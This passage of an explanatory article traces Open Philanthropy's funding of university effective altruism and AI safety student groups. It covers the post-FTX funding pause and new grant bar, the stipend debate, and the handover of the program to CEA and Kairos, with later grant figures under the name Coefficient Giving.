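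Karnofsky gave other reasons for a higher bar. Open Philanthropy had less money than a year earlier, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, and the number of projects seeking funding was growing. Alexander Berger, the other co-chief executive, reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by almost half over 2022. So it would probably have become more selective even if FTX had survived.

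The pause applied to the fellowship, along with other funding for work on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the EA community. Open Philanthropy kept accepting applications but delayed assessing most new ones. It honored existing commitments and made exceptions for urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear the new bar, especially small ones. A student who applied in November for spring semester funding might have waited longer than Open Philanthropy's usual six weeks or qualified for an exception.

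The capacity building team also led a new program for Future Fund grantees whose projects fell within Open Philanthropy's longtermist areas. Open Philanthropy promised to consider the value of stability but otherwise judge these applicants by its usual standards, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them. People could also apply if they had received FTX money but wanted to set it aside in case they had to return it.

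### How Open Philanthropy set the new bar

In January 2023, Open Philanthropy announced that the pause had ended about a month earlier. Karnofsky explained how the organization had reached its new standard.

Open Philanthropy staff roughly ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would have chosen it over the other, judging by rough estimates of impact and their own intuition. They sometimes split a large grant and ranked the parts separately, because a project's first million dollars may do much more good than its second.

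Open Philanthropy then estimated how much it could spend each year if its longtermist money had to last 20 to 50 years. It assumed, conservatively, that longtermist work would get 30 to 50 percent of all its money. Spending over 50 years instead of 20 lowers the yearly amount less than proportionally, because invested money keeps growing. For example, a funder earning 5 percent a year on $1 billion can give away about $80 million a year for 20 years or about $55 million a year for 50.

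Finally, staff divided the ranked grants into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They decided to fund tier 4 and above, as well as tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. They accepted that they might later have to stop.

By dollar value, about 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants from those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70 percent tier 5. Karnofsky thought 55 percent was a reasonable estimate of the share that would have qualified overall, but said the rest were not necessarily bad grants.

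Karnofsky nevertheless expected total longtermist giving to stay level or rise. By his middle estimate, $55 million of every $100 million a funder gave under its old standard would still qualify. The other $45 million could go to better projects that had lost their FTX money or had only just started.

Alexander Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, gave a more mathematical reason to spend more on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy assumes, when it lacks better data, that the benefit of money in a field grows with the logarithm of the total spent there, so halving the total doubles the value of an extra dollar. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund eventually to give tens of billions of dollars. Losing it cut the money expected for these risks by more than half and, by this reasoning, more than doubled the value of an extra dollar. Berger reported that grants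 for catastrophic risks did not increase much in 2023, when Open Philanthropy concentrated on hiring.

### Did the fellowship suffer?

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published figures on how many organizers it kept waiting or turned down because of the pause or the new bar. Several readers asked for the full list of tiers, and a few organizations offered to let their own rankings be made public, but the list has not appeared. The 40 to 70 percent range cannot be used as the fellowship's acceptance rate because it measures dollars across all longtermist work, where a single large grant to a research organization could outweigh grants to hundreds of organizers.

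The grant amounts are weak evidence that spending slowed. One rough estimate puts the fellowship's spending in 2022 at $3 million, or at least $250,000 a month. That would leave about $2.9 million for the 16 months to April 2024, or roughly $180,000 a month. The drop could be due to a higher bar for funding, a rush of applicants in 2022 from the programs that had just closed, or a delay in publishing later grants.

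The evidence of an effect is clearer for a city group. EA Germany had started recruiting a community manager for Berlin, and CEA had told it before the collapse that funding was not guaranteed. After the collapse, CEA had less to spend and decided that a new country or region might benefit more than another position in Germany, so it did not fund the post.

There is also no evidence that FTX's collapse caused the later cuts to organizers' pay. Open Philanthropy did not publish a reason for lowering its hourly rates. When it announced that it would stop paying undergraduates, it gave other reasons and did not mention FTX.

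### Reliance on one funder

Open Philanthropy's share of the movement's funding since then is hard to estimate because it depends on which donors are counted. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco (2025) first reported a steady decline in EA grantmaking after 2022, but withdrew that conclusion after adding more funders, including Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy. Recent totals are especially unreliable because funders often publish grants months late.

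In 2023, Open Philanthropy provided about 89 percent of the money from funders closely tied to effective altruism, excluding GiveWell. That figure covers every cause, from malaria to AI. It excludes governments and foundations that fund similar work but aren't part of the movement, and these matter far more in global health than in student groups.

By rough estimates, the main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave about $550 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave around $400 million of that, or nearly three-quarters. These funders expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, and Coefficient Giving's share would fall to a little over half, largely because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation plan to give much more. The totals may count some money twice, since funders also give to one another.

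Open Philanthropy acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures supplied "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and that other donors could correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to recognize that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that a smaller fund had already been supporting some of that work. It also said that Good Ventures was unwilling to support some promising groups, and that many of the best grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from a single source. If a group will accept no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each extra dollar from another donor lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

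Open Philanthropy said it could usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. The estimate comes from an appeal for new donors, so it deserves some caution. Open Philanthropy was also advising more than 20 of these donors. Their money makes a grantee less dependent on Good Ventures, but if they follow Open Philanthropy's advice, its mistakes still affect what gets funded. Donors who use separate advisors, such as Longview, provide more of a check.

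One argument for accepting the concentration is that the money would be hard to replace. If one funder supplies 89 percent of a movement's money, the movement's organizations must get an average of 89 percent of their budgets from it, weighted by size, unless they raise money outside the movement. Small organizations can rely on it less, but large ones mostly cannot without severe cuts. Ordinary members could not fill the gap, since even a committed effort to earn and donate more might raise only $25 million to $50 million a year. Splitting Open Philanthropy into several grantmakers would make funding decisions more independent, but it would duplicate work, and all the money would still come from Moskovitz and Tuna.

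This argument is much weaker for student groups, which cost little to fund. The whole fellowship cost at most about $3 million a year, and a second funder could have supported a few dozen groups for a fraction of that. The EA Infrastructure Fund had the money to do so in 2022 but lacked the staff to assess organizers well.

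## Why was the program divided between CEA and Kairos?

Open Philanthropy stopped funding student groups largely because the grants took so much staff time. On 10 December 2024, Eli Rose announced that Open Philanthropy would stop accepting applications from EA groups in the new year, for either organizers' pay or expenses, and referred those groups to CEA. Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety groups until July 2025, when Kairos took them over. CEA did not take on both kinds of group because it wanted to concentrate on effective altruism and had already spun off Kairos to support the AI safety groups.

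### The move to CEA

According to Rose, funding university groups well took an unusual amount of energy, and the capacity building team was giving in more areas than it had in 2022. As Open Philanthropy's total giving grew, it often looked for other organizations to run its small-grant programs. Even a $5,000 stipend application needed an evaluator and sometimes an interview.

Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, also wanted to support fewer strategies and spend less energy on them. Rose called its connection to this decision indirect. Good Ventures had not made the decision, and although it was withdrawing from research on the moral status of digital minds, it was not withdrawing from EA student groups.

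CEA was better placed than Open Philanthropy to judge the groups. Its mentors already talked to organizers during the term, and its staff met them at retreats. Open Philanthropy had little contact with organizers beyond their applications. Rose thought Open Philanthropy had been an "okay home" for the program but was not set up to be an excellent one.

The move reversed what happened in 2022, when CEA's overstretched groups team sent its paid organizers to Open Philanthropy. CEA's university team still had fewer than three full-time staff. The team put off an organizer retreat and its internship, partly to build up its grantmaking, as it explained in *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes*. Between August 2023 and June 2024 it gave 52 groups a total of $122,077 for expenses, an average of about $2,350 each, according to a 2024 review by Pijpers and colleagues. CEA was a longtime grantee of Open Philanthropy,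 so the handover changed who chose the groups more than it changed where the money came from.

CEA had also tried mentoring AI safety groups. It hired Agustín Covarrubias to do this in February 2024, and that August he and Neav Topaz left to found Kairos, taking the mentoring program with them. CEA wanted to remain "principles-first", meaning its groups would teach the general ideas of effective altruism without committing to one cause. When Rose made the announcement, Kairos was four months old, and Open Philanthropy saw no clear candidate to take over the AI safety grants.

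### Should undergraduates be paid?

Rose also announced that Open Philanthropy would stop paying undergraduates to organize groups of any kind. It would still pay the expenses of non-EA groups and the people who worked full-time on programs for their students. The announcement originally did not distinguish between undergraduates and graduate students. Rose corrected this in January 2025, explaining that graduate organizers of non-EA groups could still receive stipends because paying them was less unconventional and their time was, on average, more valuable.

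Rose described the decision about undergraduates as difficult. Open Philanthropy had surveyed organizers it funded, and on average they reported that stipends increased their motivation, effectiveness and working hours. Some could not have organized at all without the money. Rose called the overall effect substantive but "not enormous". The organizers also reported that people on campus often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves were reluctant to mention them.

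Rose gave no sample sizes or averages, so outsiders cannot tell how large either effect was. Organizers had a reason to speak well of their own pay, and they could only report their impressions of what other students thought. A survey of organizers also cannot show how many students stayed away because of the stipends.

Rose explained the decision using the idea of "weirdness points", which holds that people will tolerate only so much oddness, so advocates should save that tolerance for what matters most. An organizer who wants to discuss human extinction with strangers already has a lot to explain, and a wage, which other student clubs rarely pay, would be one more thing to defend. Rose cited an essay by George Rosenfeld, later a colleague at Open Philanthropy, whose first conversations about EA had often turned into a defense of its spending. Retreats and free food can look odd too, but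 Rose thought their benefits justified them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments. He argued that if stipends were a cost-effective way to get good organizing, dropping them to look frugal meant spending more money elsewhere to do the same amount of good. He thought this had "at least the hint of deception". Dropping stipends would also leave organizers with a harder question to answer. Instead of saying that they were paid because it was cost-effective, they would have to say that pay made sense by the group's own principles but that the funder had given it up because people found it strange. Habryka thought it was a bad start to assume that students who might be put off by stipends would not understand the reasoning, since the group hoped to teach those same students about cost-effectiveness.

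Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, called this circular. He argued that Open Philanthropy would be compromising its principles only if it believed that the change did less good overall, counting the effect on the groups' reputation, and that it clearly did not believe this. If it had misjudged the effect, it had made an ordinary mistake. Habryka replied that the same reasoning could excuse misdescribing one's principles whenever doing so led people to act better. But Rose had published the reason for the change, so organizers could repeat it truthfully, which weakens the charge of deception.

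A commenter called David T questioned whether the stipends had been cost-effective, since paid organizers may do more than volunteers but not enough to justify the expense. Student groups also exist largely to persuade people to be more altruistic, and well-paid organizers may be less persuasive. Habryka acknowledged that he was inferring Open Philanthropy's view, partly from earlier conversations in which its staff had ranked university groups well above most other grants.

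Suppose a group's results depend on its organizers' effort multiplied by the students' receptiveness. If pay raises effort by 20 percent and lowers receptiveness by 10 percent, the group achieves 8 percent more (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). If receptiveness instead falls by 20 percent, the group achieves 4 percent less, even before counting the cost of the stipends. Rose's description of the surveys is consistent with either result.

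### Students who need the money

A commenter called Jason pointed out that unpaid organizing would favor students with family money, because running a group helps people get jobs in a very competitive field. He proposed paying only organizers in financial need, at no more than the usual student wage at their university. In the United States, a funder could check whether applicants received need-based financial aid or were giving up a paid student job.

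One organizer, replying to the Centre for Effective Altruism's announcement, said a part-time grant from Open Philanthropy was the most important thing that had allowed her to set up her group. She was its only organizer and did not consider herself poor, but without the grant she would probably have had to take a job. Another reader suspected that few applicants had depended on the stipend. A third cited a survey in which 56 percent of full-time undergraduates in Britain had paid work, averaging 14.5 hours a week, about as much time as a busy organizer spends on a group.

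Banerjee's impression that most organizers came from wealthy families may not hold for the groups the fellowship funded in Nigeria, Vietnam or Zimbabwe. But need-based pay would have required more checking of small applications, which Open Philanthropy was trying to avoid.

### What CEA offered

CEA did not restore general stipends for part-time organizers. In December 2024 it said it lacked the capacity to set up a payment system but would explore the idea, and it hoped to publish more by the following summer. It does not appear to have published a decision. When CEA paused payments to groups in mid-2025 while it changed grant systems, it listed mentoring-program stipends "if applicable" among those affected, so a few organizers may have been receiving money. By 2026 its expense grants excluded stipends and salaries, and its mentoring program offered no stipends, though CEA invited applicants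 to get in touch if this affected their ability to apply.

The expense grants are also modest. They range by default from $400 a year for a small group to $9,000 for a large one, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Group Support Grants*, while the fellowship had commonly paid $2,000 to $40,000. Groups can ask for more, but they must justify exceeding guidelines such as $6 a person for snacks at an event or $150 a person for a two-night retreat. One organizer from each group must also pass a 20-to-25-minute interview about EA and organizing. About three-quarters of active lead organizers have passed.

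CEA put more effort into advice. Its mentoring program reached 223 organizers from 50 countries in 2025, up from 189 the year before. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending it 8.9 out of 10. But CEA acknowledged in a job advertisement, *Program Manager, Global Groups*, that it was "not clear that groups are reaching their potential" and that it had not yet perfected its support for volunteers.

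A separate pilot program began in July 2024 to give closer support to groups at leading universities, starting with 15 organizers at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) wants each group, by the 2026–27 academic year, to have at least 50 students complete an introductory course and at least eight newly engaged people take significant action each year. Almost all the groups had 20 or more sign-ups for the course in the autumn of 2024, so most were probably still far from these targets. The pilot resembles a program for full-time organizers at focus universities that CEA closed in 2022, but it relies on mentoring and retreats for the students who already run the groups.

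### The move to Kairos

On 22 July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed what remained of the fellowship and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos. Open Philanthropy said it valued the groups as much as before, but organizers benefited from more active support than it had given them. It thought Kairos now had a strong team and a good record of providing that support.

Kairos combined the grants with its own mentoring program to form the Pathfinder Fellowship. A new group starts with $500, then works out a longer-term budget with its mentor's help. Organizers have regular calls with their mentors, as well as workshops and an online community. According to Pathfinder, many mentors have worked at AI safety organizations and also give career advice.

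Open Philanthropy had usually paid grants to individuals, who then had to keep track of the group's money and deal with any tax. Under Pathfinder, a group that isn't a legal entity gets a fiscal sponsor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an established nonprofit that holds and manages the money for it. Organizers pay for expenses with a card that has a spending limit.

Kairos expected to fund groups at levels similar to Open Philanthropy's and to apply a similar bar, with slightly different criteria. Experienced organizers who don't need a mentor can apply just for funding at any time of year, through a process much like Open Philanthropy's. Kairos also kept the rule that only graduate students could receive stipends, which was still in force in July 2026, according to *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026).

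| | Open Philanthropy, late 2024 | CEA, 2026 | Kairos, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | EA, AI safety and related subjects | EA | AI safety and AI policy |
| Part-time undergraduates in the US | $21–27 an hour | No pay | No pay |
| Part-time graduate students in the US | $25–32 an hour | No pay | Stipends for some |
| Group expenses | Usually $2,000–40,000 a year, used flexibly | Usually $400–9,000 a year, with guidelines for each item | $500 at first, then an agreed budget |
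| Mentoring | None | Separate program | Included, but not required for a grant |

The division left some student groups without an obvious funder. The fellowship had been open to groups on forecasting, rationality and biosecurity, but when it closed, Open Philanthropy named successors only for EA and AI safety groups. An EA group can use CEA's money for a project on one of these other subjects, and organizations with full-time staff could still apply to Open Philanthropy directly. In 2022, Zabel had hoped to see more independent rationality groups, but students who wanted to start one no longer had a program meant for them.

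### Larger grants under a new name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving that November. It had started out working mainly with one donor and now advised many. It chose the new name because a coefficient multiplies whatever is next to it.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. It said it was increasing its spending mainly because advanced AI might arrive within a few years and because organizations needed time to grow before an expected wave of new donations.

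Staff time was still the main limit on what Open Philanthropy could do. It once approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. That was more than the fellowship had spent on all its groups by April 2024. A funder in this position has good reason to make one large grant to an organization that can handle the small ones.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years. That is $25 million a year, more than eight times what the fellowship cost at its height, but student groups will receive only part of it. Kairos also runs career workshops, a residency for people who want to do non-research work in AI safety, and SPAR, a part-time research program that was expected to accept more than 500 people in its latest round. It plans to start an incubator for new organizations in 2027. For student groups, it wants to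 start more groups at top universities, fund more student events, and pay regional organizers who each support several groups. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and 12 when it announced the grant.

One reason for this expansion was that students seemed to be starting useful work sooner. Kairos once estimated that its most promising participants would take one to three years to have an effect. By 2026 it estimated five to nine months, partly because more of them were making risky moves such as leaving university to work on AI safety. If the newer estimate is right, student groups can still be worthwhile for a funder who expects advanced AI within a few years. But it covers only the strongest participants, roughly the top 30 percent in Pathfinder.

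### What Kairos has achieved

Kairos reported that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. The lower figure probably dates from the pilot at CEA, since Kairos's first independent round, in 2024, already had 35 organizers. Some of the later growth must have come from groups that Open Philanthropy had been funding before the handover.

Kairos also found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after participating in any of its programs. Kairos used an AI agent to search for everyone in its past records, and staff then checked each match and whether the employer was truly committed to AI safety or policy. Kairos considers the total conservative. It did not say how many of the 80 came through Pathfinder or how many people it had searched for. Kairos says SPAR alone had 309 participants in autumn 2025, so the 80 are probably a small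 minority of all participants.

The count cannot show how many of these people would have found such jobs anyway. Kairos selects applicants who already care about AI safety, and public interest in the subject has risen sharply. Kairos believes its programs were the main cause in a large fraction of cases, because many of the 80 had taken part in no other AI safety programs and because participants' survey answers changed from before the programs to after. But someone who joined only Kairos's programs might have joined another if Kairos had not existed, and people's plans can change over a semester for other reasons. A better test would compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected.

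In its older study of group members, CEA judged that groups had made a moderate or strong difference to only about a quarter of those who had taken significant action. The same proportion of Kairos's 80 would be about 20 people. The real number could be much higher or lower, since Kairos runs more intensive programs and counted only full-time jobs.

A list of people in AI safety jobs also leaves out anyone who went on to make AI more powerful instead. When Kairos announced its grant on LessWrong, one reader asked how it would keep the people it trained from helping AI companies move faster. An organizer familiar with Kairos replied that accidentally training one researcher who sped up AI for every safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile, because safety is more neglected, and that Kairos's real ratio was much better. The reader was not persuaded, and asked what would happen if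 equal numbers joined a field with nine researchers improving AI for every one working on safety. If 90 people were improving AI and 10 were working on safety, adding ten to each group would increase safety researchers' share of the field, but it would also increase the number of people speeding up AI by 11 percent. The reader wanted a serious effort to encourage people to leave jobs in which they were making things worse.
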